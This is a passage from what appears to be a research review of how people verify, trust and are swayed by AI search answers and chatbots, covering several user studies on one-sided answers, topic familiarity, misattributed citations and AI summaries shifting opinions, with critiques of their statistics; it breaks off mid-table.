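Experts can also check one part of an answer carefully and ignore another. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes ten experts testing a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one deliberately checked whether its full references were correct. The others found wrong references only by accident.

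No novices took part in either study. It is reasonable to expect that they would miss more, but neither study tested it.

### How often the answers took one side

The preprint also reports an audit in which Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions from the sessions, 168 of them debate questions, to the same three AI systems in August 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the position that the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that position and one against it. By this measure, 50% to 80% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided, depending on the system.

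Under this test, an answer would count as balanced even if it made seventeen statements in favour of zoos and only one against. But an answer made up entirely of neutral statements would count as one-sided.

The wording of the questions matters more. Someone who asks why zoos should exist is asking for reasons in favour, and a system that lists them has done what the person wanted. The 50% to 80% is therefore the rate for leading questions, and it would presumably be lower for "Should zoos exist?" Still, people do ask leading questions, and one participant, P19, wanted to hear "the flip side of the argument" and did not get it.

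Perplexity gave one-sided answers most often, even though its answers were the longest, averaging 18.8 statements. It also used very confident language in more than 90% of its answers, whatever the type of question, while Copilot and YouChat used less confident language on debate questions than on technical ones.

The audit also supports the complaint about misattribution. About a third of the citations from Copilot and YouChat, and more than half of those from Perplexity, pointed to a page that did not support the statement. GPT-4o made these judgements. When two people repeated 100 of its decisions about whether a source supported a statement, their answers correlated moderately with its own (0.62). The correlation for confidence ratings was 0.72. Neither comparison covered the "for" and "against" labels, which the one-sidedness figure depends on.

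Language models may be too lenient when judging citations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, and a language model assessed the same claims. The model and the researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher did not. If GPT-4o was similarly lenient in the 2024 audit, the true rate of bad citations was higher than the audit reported.

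Newer systems did not do much better on balance. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put the same questions to more recent systems in August 2025. GPT-5 with web search gave one-sided answers to 69.7% of the debate questions. The team also tested "deep research" modes, which run many searches and write a long report. Their rates ran from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Copilot's version. (The paper's figures for the three older systems seem to repeat the 2024 results, so they don't show whether those systems improved.)

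The GPT-5 reports averaged 142 statements across all the questions, but more than half of the reports on debate questions apparently contained nothing on one of the two sides. This is surprising for such long texts, and the labelling model may have missed brief concessions. Confidence was less of a problem, since no more than 20% of any newer system's debate answers were both one-sided and very confident. These systems are now more than a year old.

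### What the study can show about expertise

Everyone in the sessions was an expert, so we can't tell how their rate of one click per AI answer compares with that of novices. It also can't be compared with the checking rates of ordinary users in other studies, such as the one by Ding and colleagues, because the researchers encouraged the experts to explore the results in depth and click on links while someone watched.

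The experts were also an unusual group, because nine of the 21 worked in artificial intelligence or human-computer interaction and probably knew more than most about how these systems fail. A historian or a surgeon may know their own subject just as well but not know that AI systems can misattribute citations.

The paper does not separate clicks on questions in participants' own fields from clicks on debate questions, but its averages allow a rough estimate. If about half the debate questions were for participants' views and half against, debate questions drew an average of about 2.0 hovers and 1.1 clicks each. The averages for all AI answers were about 2.1 hovers and 1.0 clicks. If those cover both halves of the session, technical questions also drew about two hovers and one click each. These estimates show no sign that experts checked more or less when they knew the subject.

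The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used t-tests that treat every observation as independent, although each person did several searches. The size of the p-values shows this. If each person counted once, the comparison of Google with Perplexity would have 28 observations (21 people on Google and seven on Perplexity), and the reported difference in hovering (*t* = 13.0) would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The paper reports 1.56 × 10⁻²³, which takes about 100 observations. A participant who habitually opens a lot of links therefore counted several times. The seven Perplexity users were also among the 21 who used Google, so the two groups were not separate.

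The difference between Google and the AI systems would almost certainly hold up under a better test. Even if each of the 21 people had contributed only one search, a gap of 2.8 clicks would be far too large to be due to chance, because the counts typically varied by only about one click.

Less evidence supports the result on agreement. Its averages and p-values are consistent with roughly two dozen questions of each kind, or little more than one of each per person. Repeated observations from the same person are therefore a minor problem, and the difference is still large. But with so few questions, a handful of especially provocative ones could account for much of the difference. Participants had also just told the researchers their opinions, which may have made them want to look fair-minded when they saw the opposing case.

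### Varying familiarity and controversy together

Even if the paper had split its clicks by type of question, it could not have separated familiarity from controversy, because the two changed together:

| | Mostly undisputed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant is an expert** | Technical questions from their own field | Not tested |
| **Participant is not an expert** | Not tested | Most debate questions |

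An experiment could compare experts and non-experts on both disputed and undisputed questions by asking nutritionists and engineers how much iron spinach contains and whether governments should tax meat, then asking both groups a similar pair of questions about bridges. This would show whether knowledge reduces checking only on undisputed questions. No study seems to have done this while recording which sources people open.

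*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) comes closest to testing how familiarity and controversy together affect source checking. It compares students with and without a background in chemistry on divisive topics inside and outside that field, and records their time and clicks between their initial and final opinions. Because all the topics are divisive, it varies familiarity but not controversy. The clicks are also through information that the researchers supplied, so they don't measure whether students open a source to check an answer.

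*MetaCues* (2026) reports an experiment in which 146 people used AI search to explore one of two topics. They rated the social media topic as somewhat more familiar than the music topic (2.85 against 2.36). People in every group clicked an average of 2.5 to 2.8 sources, with no significant difference between the topics. But half a point is a small gap in familiarity, and two topics can differ in many other ways that affect clicking. In their 2025 experiment, He and Liu also asked people how familiar they were with their topics, but all three topics were controversial, and the researchers used the ratings only to adjust their other results.

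Usage logs could supply far more data than 21 sessions. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) introduces a public dataset of 258,935 queries and 432,059 recorded actions from people using two AI tools for finding and summarising research. In one of the tools, clicking a citation opens a card with the supporting extract and a link to the paper, so the logs can capture people checking an answer without opening the paper. Researchers could sort the queries by how disputed the subject is, but familiarity would be harder to study. The public version leaves out user identifiers to protect privacy, so nobody outside the team can compare how the same person checks answers inside and outside their own field.

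## Whether knowing the topic makes people check a chatbot's answer

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt they knew a topic were more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answer, but it is unclear whether they checked the answers less. The researchers recorded the pages people opened and asked how familiar they were with each topic.

Research on conventional search gave some reason to expect that familiarity would reduce checking. Kelly and Cool (2002), in *The effects of topic familiarity on information search behavior*, found that people who knew a topic better searched more efficiently and spent less time reading. Wen, Ruthven and Borlund (2006), in *The Effects on Topic Familiarity on Online Search Behaviour*, asked 18 students to find good sources on a familiar topic and an unfamiliar one. The students recommended an average of 9.9 sources on the familiar topic and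 12.6 on the unfamiliar one, where they found accuracy hard to judge and looked instead for specific facts and for agreement between sources. In *Topic familiarity and its effects on term selection and browsing*, however, people using a search system with a built-in thesaurus browsed about twice as many terms on familiar topics as on unfamiliar ones. In all these studies, people had to look through the material to find anything, whereas someone using a chatbot can take its answer without reading further.

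### Six questions with misleading answers

Yazan and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and kept 199 after removing those who paid little attention. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions on pages that already displayed an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned at random.

| Question, in brief | Right answer | Chatbot's wrong answer |
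|---|---|---|
| Investment firm that committed a $5 billion India fund in 2025 | None | BlackRock |
| Country with the most forest per person | Suriname | French Guiana |
| Year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right | 2009 | 2000 |
| First non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror | Bottlenose dolphins | Asian elephants |
| South American country second to Brazil in plant biodiversity | Colombia | Venezuela |
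| Single man-eating animal that has killed the most people | Champawat tigress | Anopheles mosquito |

The researchers made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading answer in search results. French Guiana, for example, has more forest per person than Suriname, but it is a French territory, not a country. Elephants passed the mirror test in 2006, five years after dolphins, but the elephant study became better known. Someone who knew a little about these subjects might have found the wrong answer more convincing than someone who knew nothing.

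Some participants got a neutral chatbot and others got a warm one, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", added some emojis and closed with a friendly line. Both linked to sources. A button below the chatbot opened a page of Google results without an AI Overview, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. They received a bonus of £0.10 per question.

After each question, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 10, their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 7, and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. At the end, they rated their trust in chatbots generally and their understanding of seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination". Yazan and colleagues call this last measure chatbot literacy.

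### Familiarity and wrong answers

The researchers used the same kind of model that Chapekis and colleagues used for clicks on Google, with a separate term for each person and each question. The coefficients below show how much the log-odds change when a rating rises by one standard deviation. When the chatbot was right, agreeing with it meant answering correctly, so one column covers both.

| One standard deviation more | Chatbot right: person answers correctly | Chatbot wrong: person answers correctly | Chatbot wrong: person agrees with it |
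|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 0.35 | −0.45 | 0.42 |
| Confidence | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.38 | −0.29 |
| Trust in chatbots | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| Chatbot literacy | −0.15 (not significant) | 0.41 | −0.15 (not significant) |

In the model, a typical participant who used the neutral chatbot and got a wrong answer from it on their first question had a 35% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer, or 46% if they were one standard deviation more familiar with the topic. Their chance of agreeing with a right answer also rose with familiarity, from 75% to 81%. People who felt familiar with a topic therefore seem to have been more willing to agree in general, and no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is not very strong, because when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, the coefficient of familiarity on agreement fell to 0.19 and was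 no longer significant.

Even the "more familiar" participants usually rated their familiarity with the topic low. Average familiarity ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 7, depending on the question, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. A participant one standard deviation above average would have given a rating of about 3.6, still below the middle of the scale. The comparison is therefore mostly between people who knew almost nothing and people who knew a little. These questions were especially likely to mislead people who knew a little, whereas a specialist in animal cognition would probably have remembered the dolphins.

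Another problem is that participants rated their familiarity after answering, so the answer could have affected the rating. Someone who accepted that elephants came first may have felt they had known it all along, while someone who found three websites that disagreed may have felt less familiar with the topic than when they started. Either effect could produce the pattern in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

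When the chatbot was wrong, more confident participants were more often right, and confidence predicted accuracy better than familiarity with the topic did. But participants rated both afterwards, so some may have been confident because they had just found a page contradicting the chatbot.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants with higher chatbot literacy answered more questions correctly, but they did not agree with the chatbot significantly less often. This is possible because each question had four options, so a person could reject the chatbot's answer and still choose another wrong one. Those with higher literacy may have been better at finding the right answer once they doubted the chatbot's.

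For the same typical participant, the chatbot's warm tone raised the chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from 35% to 53%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, but the coefficient for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, against 0.72 for wrong ones) and narrowly missed significance. The warm tone may therefore have increased agreement whether or not the answer was right.

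One of the chatbot's "wrong" answers is also debatable. The researchers acknowledge that 2000, when Estonia passed its law on internet access, would be correct if the question were about the first country to declare access a human right. They counted 2009, for France, as correct because they considered that the first official recognition of a *basic* human right. Participants did worst on this question, and some who agreed with the chatbot may have interpreted the wording differently.

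### People who always check and people who never do

The browser extension showed that 82 participants opened at least one page outside AI tools for each of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Only 54 opened outside pages for some questions and not others.

The accuracy of the chatbot's answer made practically no difference to whether people opened such a page (a coefficient of 0.02). These participants showed no sign of recognizing which answers most needed checking, perhaps because the wrong ones sounded as plausible as the right ones.

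Each standard deviation increase in familiarity was associated with 25% lower odds of opening a page (coefficient −0.29), with a margin of error from about 47% lower to 6% higher. The experiment therefore does not show that familiarity reduces checking, but it can't rule out a considerable reduction. Most of the information about whether a person checks less on familiar topics comes from 54 people, because the other 145 always or never checked, however familiar the question was.

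Trust in chatbots predicted much more clearly whether people checked, with a coefficient of −2.72. For an otherwise typical participant facing a wrong answer, the model's predicted chance of opening a page is 61% at average trust and 9% at one standard deviation above average. One participant, who used ChatGPT all day, admitted trusting it "blindly". People were also more likely to open a page if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. Chatbot literacy and the chatbot's tone made no significant difference.

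Yazan and colleagues take this to mean that existing trust determines whether people check. But participants rated their trust at the end, after the chatbot had given them three wrong answers. Those who checked were more likely to have discovered the errors, so checking may have lowered their trust. Ding and colleagues' study has the same problem, and only a trust rating taken before the first question would solve it.

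The figure of 82 consistent checkers also depends on a generous definition of checking. A page of Google results counted as a page outside AI tools, and the median was one outside page per question, so some of these people may have glanced at the results without opening any. Participants opened roughly 2,000 pages outside AI tools, and the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of them. People who doubted the answer nearly always ran their own search and ignored the cited sources, though the search button on every page made searching especially easy.

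When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 actually opened a page for some answers and not for others. Some participants may have meant that they looked harder at certain answers, which would not show up in a record of whether they opened a page.

This makes it risky to rely on surveys about checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's output, and 51% said they did so selectively. One participant was more likely to verify an answer they could not judge from their own knowledge, which is consistent with familiarity reducing checking. But the researchers thought most people who didn't verify answers lacked the subject knowledge to do so, which would suggest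 that familiarity increases checking. Both could be true, since people who don't know a subject have more reason to check an answer but may not know how.

The stakes may also affect whether people check. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues had little to lose if they were wrong about mosquitoes, but they could earn a bonus and had a search button in front of them. They had also agreed to let a browser extension track them, which put off most of the people who began the survey. It is therefore hard to say whether they checked more or less than they would have at home. The questions were also politically neutral, unlike the debate questions in the study of experts, so participants had little reason to want the chatbot to be wrong.

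### Why more searching did not mean more right answers

Opening more pages outside AI tools had no measurable relationship with accuracy (−0.03). Opening more AI pages, such as another chatbot or a Google AI summary, was associated with slightly higher accuracy (0.20).

Yazan and colleagues attribute the first result to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. Participants saw the chatbot's answer first, and many seem to have taken a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. Such pages were easy to find even when the chatbot was wrong, because the researchers had taken the wrong answers from common search results. Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries, for example, put Venezuela ahead of Colombia.

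People also need some knowledge of a topic to make use of what a page says. Al-Maskari and Sanderson (2006), in *The Effects of Topic Familiarity on User search behavior*, had 44 students pick answers to factual questions from lists produced by an early question-answering system. Some lists gave only the answers, and others added a sentence or two of context from the web. Context raised accuracy from 53.3% to 62.7% when students knew the topic but couldn't remember the answer, but only from 44.9% to 47.7% when they didn't know the topic. The paper gives no significance test for these two groups, but the pattern could help explain why web pages were of so little use to participants who rated their familiarity at about 2 out of 7.

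Yazan and colleagues explain the second result by saying that another AI tool might do better because it can search several pages and reconcile them. They suggest consulting one to avoid over-reliance, but their own data give two reasons for caution.

The benefit appeared mainly when the original chatbot was right (a coefficient of 0.53). When it was wrong, the coefficient was 0.11 and not significant. A second AI tool may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones. The researchers found that AI search summaries also tended to make mistakes on these questions.

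They also separated differences between people from differences within the same person. People who generally opened more AI pages were more accurate (0.29), but they were no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more than usual (0.00). If a second AI answer had helped, accuracy should have risen on those questions. The people who consulted other AI tools may have been more careful or better at searching in ways the study did not measure. They may also have used extra tools on the hardest questions, which would hide a real benefit.

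Participants did slightly better when they sent the experiment's own chatbot more messages than they usually did (within-person effect 0.15). The chatbot gave a first answer that was fixed in advance but could search the web again when someone replied, so asking it more questions may sometimes have produced a better answer.

### Confidence before searching

Mayerhofer and colleagues' study of health questions avoids the timing problem because its 22 participants gave their ratings before searching. They thought aloud as they worked and could use web search, a chatbot or both. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and did not link to sources.

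| Tools used | Sessions | Average confidence beforehand (1 to 7) | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | 17 | 3.47 | 76% |
| Web search only | 26 | 2.46 | 77% |
| Both | 45 | 2.20 | 47% |

People who relied on the chatbot alone had been more confident in their initial answer than people who used both tools. The researchers found no similar link between relying on the chatbot alone and having a correct initial answer. People's confidence, rather than their accuracy, therefore seems to have made them content with the chatbot.

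Part of this difference in confidence comes from the questions. Participants were most confident about whether dental sealants prevent decay, and they often used the chatbot alone for that question. They were much less confident about antioxidants and traction, which most of them got wrong, and they usually used both tools for those questions. If each participant had had the average confidence for their question, confidence would have averaged 2.93 in the chatbot-only sessions and 2.32 in the sessions with both tools. That difference of 0.61 is about half of the observed 1.27. The other half may reflect personal confidence, but there were only 17 chatbot-only sessions.

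The low accuracy (47%) in sessions with both tools has a similar explanation. People whose first search gave a clear answer could stop, while those who got a confusing one had reason to try the other tool. The low figure therefore doesn't show that using both tools made people less accurate.

The researchers also recorded whether people used any of four tactics to verify what they found: judging whether a source was trustworthy, comparing the quality of sources, looking for agreement between sources, and comparing new information with what they already knew. In the 17 chatbot-only sessions, they recorded only one use of these tactics. That participant asked the chatbot which studies supported its claim and ended up with the right answer. Another participant noticed that the chatbot gave no source and that there was no way to verify its claim, but still said they would trust it "100%".

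Across all 88 sessions, using at least one of the tactics had almost no correlation with getting the right answer (0.03). As in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, more checking did not come with more right answers, though people may have checked most on the hardest questions. The most common tactic, judging a website by its name, was also the least demanding because it does not require comparing the site's claims with anything.

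### Trust transference

Comparing an answer with what people already know is the only one of those tactics that needs no other source, so it is especially tempting when an answer looks familiar. Capra and Arguello (2023), in *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, saw a risk in this. They gave ten university students a similar combination of web search and a GPT-3.5 chatbot and asked them to research three topics: osmosis and diffusion, measures for choosing stocks, and the causes of income disparity in the United States.

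Several students said in interviews that their trust depended on how much they already knew about the topic. One thought they should check the chatbot's advice on stocks because they knew nothing about the subject, but was less concerned about the other two topics, where its answers agreed with what they knew. Another found it easier to trust the chatbot when it confirmed what they already thought.

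Capra and Arguello worried that this trust could spread from familiar claims to unfamiliar ones, an effect they called trust transference. For example, if a chatbot gives three reasons for income disparity and a reader recognises two as true, the reader may believe the third without any separate evidence for it.

Such an inference is sometimes reasonable. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, with each claim 95% likely to be true, and half are poor, with each claim 65% likely to be true. Before a reader checks anything, each claim has an 80% chance of being true. If the reader confirms two claims, the answer is more likely to be a good one, and the chance that a third claim is true rises to about 85%. But if errors occur independently at the same rate in every answer, confirming two claims leaves the chance for the third at 80%.

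Even the rise to 85% may be too large, because the claims a reader recognises aren't a random sample. They are likely to be the best-known ones, which probably appear many times in a language model's training data. The unfamiliar claim is more likely to be obscure, and the model may be less reliable on it.

Familiarity with a topic can also help people spot errors. One of the ten students had a background in biology and used the chatbot as a refresher on osmosis, expecting to recognise a wrong answer. This only works for claims the person knows enough to judge, and they may not notice when a claim is outside their knowledge.

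Based on interviews with students, Capra and Arguello identified trust transference as a danger, but they did not report anyone accepting a particular false claim in this way. Their study was also exploratory, and one researcher analysed the interviews in less than a week. The experiment by Yazan and colleagues could not detect trust transference either, because participants chose a single answer to each question and did not judge the other claims in the chatbot's text. A direct test would put the same false claim among true statements that only some readers already know, then compare how many readers in each group believe the false claim and how many open a source to check it.

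## How familiarity affects opinion change after reading an AI summary

The questions in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues had right answers. On a debated issue, an AI answer can also change a reader's opinion, and one large experiment suggests that some summaries do this more when the reader knows little about the issue. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results and then asked for their views. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who measured AI Overviews.)

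### One page, two possible summaries

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific in April 2025, matching the sample to the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person saw one of four issues at random: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods.

Participants assigned to the topic of raw milk saw the query "what should i know about raw milk?" and twelve results in random order, each with a headline, a short extract and an invented web address. Four results described benefits, such as fewer childhood allergies, and four described harms, such as kidney failure. The other four were neutral, explaining pasteurisation or state sales laws.

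Of the participants, 396 saw only these twelve search results. The rest also saw a summary of about 100 words, labelled "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same twelve results, with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms. People who saw the benefit summary read that raw milk aids digestion and supports the immune system, but their search results still included the four warnings.

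Participants then rated drinking raw milk on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), which the researchers averaged into one attitude score. They also rated how likely they were to drink it and whether they supported restrictions on its sale.

### How far opinions moved

| Difference from the group with no summary, in points | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
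|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

Reading one short summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.25 for benefit summaries and 0.27 for harm summaries), which is small compared with the differences between people. On the six-point scale, average attitude was 3.43 without a summary, just below the midpoint of 3.5. It was 3.81 with a benefit summary and 3.05 with a harm summary. Each shift of 0.38 is about what we would see if three people in eight moved one point and the rest didn't move.

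Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries also shifted intentions and policy support. But their test compares all three groups at once, so it can be significant even if only one kind of summary has an effect. Harm summaries clearly changed both outcomes, but benefit summaries may not have changed either one. The effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly in strength, so these results don't show that harm summaries are more persuasive.

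The survey asked about support for restrictions, which a summary of harms should increase, yet the policy score fell. This fits the researchers' conclusion only if they reversed the scale so that a low score means strong support.

### Whether the first thing read acts as an anchor

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Moving a benefit summary to the top added 0.15 points to its effect, which was not significant by itself. Moving a harm summary to the top added a significant 0.26 points. Placement had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

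Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring on the first thing people read. But anchoring can't be the main reason summaries change attitudes, because summaries in the middle of the page still shifted average attitudes by 0.31 points towards the benefits or 0.26 towards the harms, more than half the shift from summaries at the top.

About 78% of participants said they had noticed and read the summary when it was at the top, compared with 73% when it was in the middle. Those extra readers would account for only a small part of the placement effect, although people may also have read the summary more carefully at the top.

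Earlier research on ordinary search results gives less support to anchoring. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions ten results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Every list had equal numbers of results for and against, but some lists put one side higher. The ranking did not affect how people's attitudes changed. Exploratory analyses suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined.

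The same thing could have happened with the AI summaries. A benefit summary repeated arguments from the results, so its readers saw the case for raw milk twice and the case against it once. Xu and colleagues tried to rule out unequal exposure by comparing reading times across the five groups and found no significant difference. But the four groups with summaries averaged 99 seconds on the page, compared with 86 for the group without one, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance if those four groups are combined.

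In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reading order more directly. They asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, after reading an AI summary and four customer reviews. Some people read the summary first and others read the reviews first. The summary shifted attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but only 0.4 when it followed the reviews. The reviews were equally influential in either position. People seem to have discounted the AI summary once they had read the reviews. Simple anchoring on whatever came first wouldn't explain this result, because the reviews should then also have lost influence when they came second.

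People were also poor judges of the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although it had changed their opinion more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases. In the search experiment, participants rated summaries at the top as no more useful or trustworthy than those in the middle, although the top ones changed attitudes more.

### Where familiarity made a difference

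Researchers call a variable a moderator if the size of an effect depends on it. To test whether familiarity moderated the effect of the summaries, Xu and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

attitude = *a* + *b* × summary + *c* × familiarity + *d* × summary × familiarity

"Summary" is 1 for people who saw a summary and 0 for people who didn't, and familiarity is a rating from 1 to 6. The summary's effect is therefore *b* + *d* × familiarity. The interaction coefficient, *d*, is how much that effect changes with each extra point of familiarity.

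For benefit summaries, each additional point of familiarity was associated with a 0.19-point smaller effect on attitudes (*d* = −0.19, *p* = .003). If the summary moved a person of average familiarity by the overall 0.38 points, it would move someone one point less familiar by about 0.57 and someone one point more familiar by about 0.19. It would have no effect on someone two points above average.

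| Interaction with familiarity | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | −0.19 (*p* = .003) | not significant (*p* = .630) |
| Intention | −0.20 (*p* = .003) | −0.11 (*p* = .103) |
| Policy support | −0.09 (*p* = .146) | not significant (*p* = .459) |

Harm summaries changed attitudes by about the same amount however familiar people were with the issue. They lowered intentions to drink raw milk more among people who were more familiar with the issue (interaction = −0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

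Both interactions for intentions are negative, which is odd. If familiarity made people harder to persuade, both kinds of summary should have had less effect on familiar people, and the harm interaction would have been positive. The explanation may lie in the group without a summary, since both interactions depend on comparisons with those same 396 people. If the familiar people in that group happened to be unusually willing to drink raw milk or eat GMO foods, then among familiar people the effect of benefit summaries would look weaker than it was and the effect of harm summaries would look stronger.

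Comparing the two kinds of summary avoids this problem. The gap in intentions between their readers shrinks by only about 0.09 points for each point of familiarity (0.20 − 0.11). The result for attitudes changes less under this comparison. A *p*-value of .630 implies a harm interaction of roughly 0.03 in either direction, so the gap in attitudes would shrink by between 0.16 and 0.22 points.

Caution is also warranted because the analysis of familiarity was exploratory and involved 12 tests, alongside another 12 on trust in AI. The predictions the researchers registered in advance were about the presence and placement of summaries. The two results with *p*-values of .003 meet the threshold of about .004 under a standard correction for 12 tests, but narrowly miss the threshold of about .002 for all 24.

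Participants rated their familiarity afterwards, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The researchers here didn't want to draw attention to the topic beforehand. Someone persuaded by unexpected arguments for raw milk may have realised how little they had known and so rated their familiarity low.

### Trust in AI

People with more general trust in AI moved further in the direction of the summary they read, as one would expect if trust made them easier to persuade. Each extra point of trust, also on a six-point scale, increased the effect of benefit summaries by 0.25 points on attitudes (*p* = .001) and 0.22 on intentions (*p* = .007). With harm summaries, each extra point made the effect more negative by 0.16 points on intentions (*p* = .045) and 0.17 on policy support (*p* = .023), but made no significant difference to attitudes.

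But participants answered this question, too, after seeing the page, so a summary they found convincing may have raised their trust. The result also conflicts with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports a preregistered test of political persuasion by language models. In that test, neither people who trusted the models more nor people who followed fewer kinds of news were measurably easier to persuade.

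### Why less familiar people might move more

Xu and colleagues suggest that people are more open to arguments they haven't heard before, citing a 1965 experiment by Sears and Freedman on opinion change. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. A featured snippet is an extract from a single web page that a search engine displays above the other results. The researchers gave 182 people without strong opinions a results page on school uniforms, intellectual property or whether obesity is a disease, with a snippet for or against. People's opinions moved towards the snippet, and some said that it or another result had raised something new; one, for example, had not thought about medical patents before.

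Of the 99 people whose explanations the researchers could compare, 32 adopted the snippet's type of argument, such as a moral or an economic one. The researchers expected about 14 by chance, assuming all seven types were equally likely, but some arguments come to mind more easily than others.

Novelty can't fully explain the effect of the AI summaries, because they contained only information from the twelve results, which the group without a summary could also see. The summaries would have had to make people notice the new arguments or give them more weight. It is also unclear why novelty would matter for benefits but not for harms.

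Another possibility is that people who know an issue have already made up their minds. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) offers this explanation for why attitudes changed less among people who felt knowledgeable about a debated topic. Xu and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the search, so they cannot separate the effect of knowing about raw milk from the effect of already having a firm view of it.

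This may also be why familiarity seemed to have the opposite effect in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where it was associated with accepting more wrong answers. Far fewer people have a firm opinion on which country has the most forest per person than on fluoride.

### Why a changed opinion is not over-reliance

A person who thinks less of raw milk after reading that it can carry *E. coli* has not made a mistake. An attitude score can't measure over-reliance because it doesn't show whether a person accepted any false claims. Some of the pages contained factual errors. The researchers corrected these afterwards but didn't ask whether people had believed them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes a more suitable method. Participants read a misleading AI-written article and answered questions designed to show whether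 they relied on its specific claims, separately from how much they trusted AI in general.

Still, the findings give some cause for concern. Everyone assigned to an issue had the same twelve search results, yet people shown benefit summaries ended up about 0.77 points more favourable than people shown harm summaries. That difference came from the instructions given to GPT-4o, so the evidence on the page cannot justify it. At least one group must have formed a less accurate overall view than the search results supported, though the experiment can't show which. Real AI answers to such a neutral question may be more balanced, and a balanced summary might hardly change opinions.

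It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because participants answered the survey immediately after viewing the page. In a trial described in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, an AI assistant improved attitudes to vaccines at first, but the improvement faded.

The participants also couldn't check any sources, because none of the links on the mock page worked. The experiment can't show whether less familiar people would have opened more sources, or whether doing so would have changed their minds back. Bink and colleagues did provide working links, and only 17.6% of their participants clicked any. In their study, opinion change differed by 0.70 standard deviations between people shown a snippet in favour and people shown one against, compared with about 0.5 between the benefit and harm groups in the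 AI experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Bink and colleagues chose people with mild opinions and measured how much each person's opinion changed. Still, the results suggest that working links would not have weakened the effect of the AI summaries much, because most people would not have used them.

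## Trust, clicks and reading time across nine public topics

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) covered nine public topics, from gun control to adult vaccines. It kept the text the same and varied how it was presented, whereas the experiment on raw milk and fluoride varied the content of an AI summary. Telling people that AI had written a text had little effect on how much they trusted it. Adding links to sources raised trust, and trust was not measurably lower when one of the links was bad.

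### One text, six presentations

In January 2024, Li and Aral entered nine queries into Google and saved the AI Overviews it returned. That spring they showed the texts to 4,927 US adults recruited through Prolific. Each person read and rated all nine in random order, one per page. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Li and Aral randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. The comparison group saw the AI Overviews without links. Another group saw the same text in the box Google uses for featured snippets, with a false statement that generative AI had not created it. They call this "traditional search", but it was still a single text. The experiment therefore tests the AI label and the look of the box, not the difference between reading an answer and choosing from a list of links. The other four groups saw the AI Overviews with one addition each.

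Participants rated how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased the text seemed, each on a seven-point scale. Trust was the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the text with a friend interested in the topic.

| Compared with an AI answer without links | People | Trust | Willingness to share | Clicks per page | Seconds per page |
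|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, labelled as not AI | 842 | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.14 | −0.57 | −2.5 |
| Links to sources | 785 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.33 | +5.9 |
| Explanation of how the AI works | 812 | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.44 | −1.3 |
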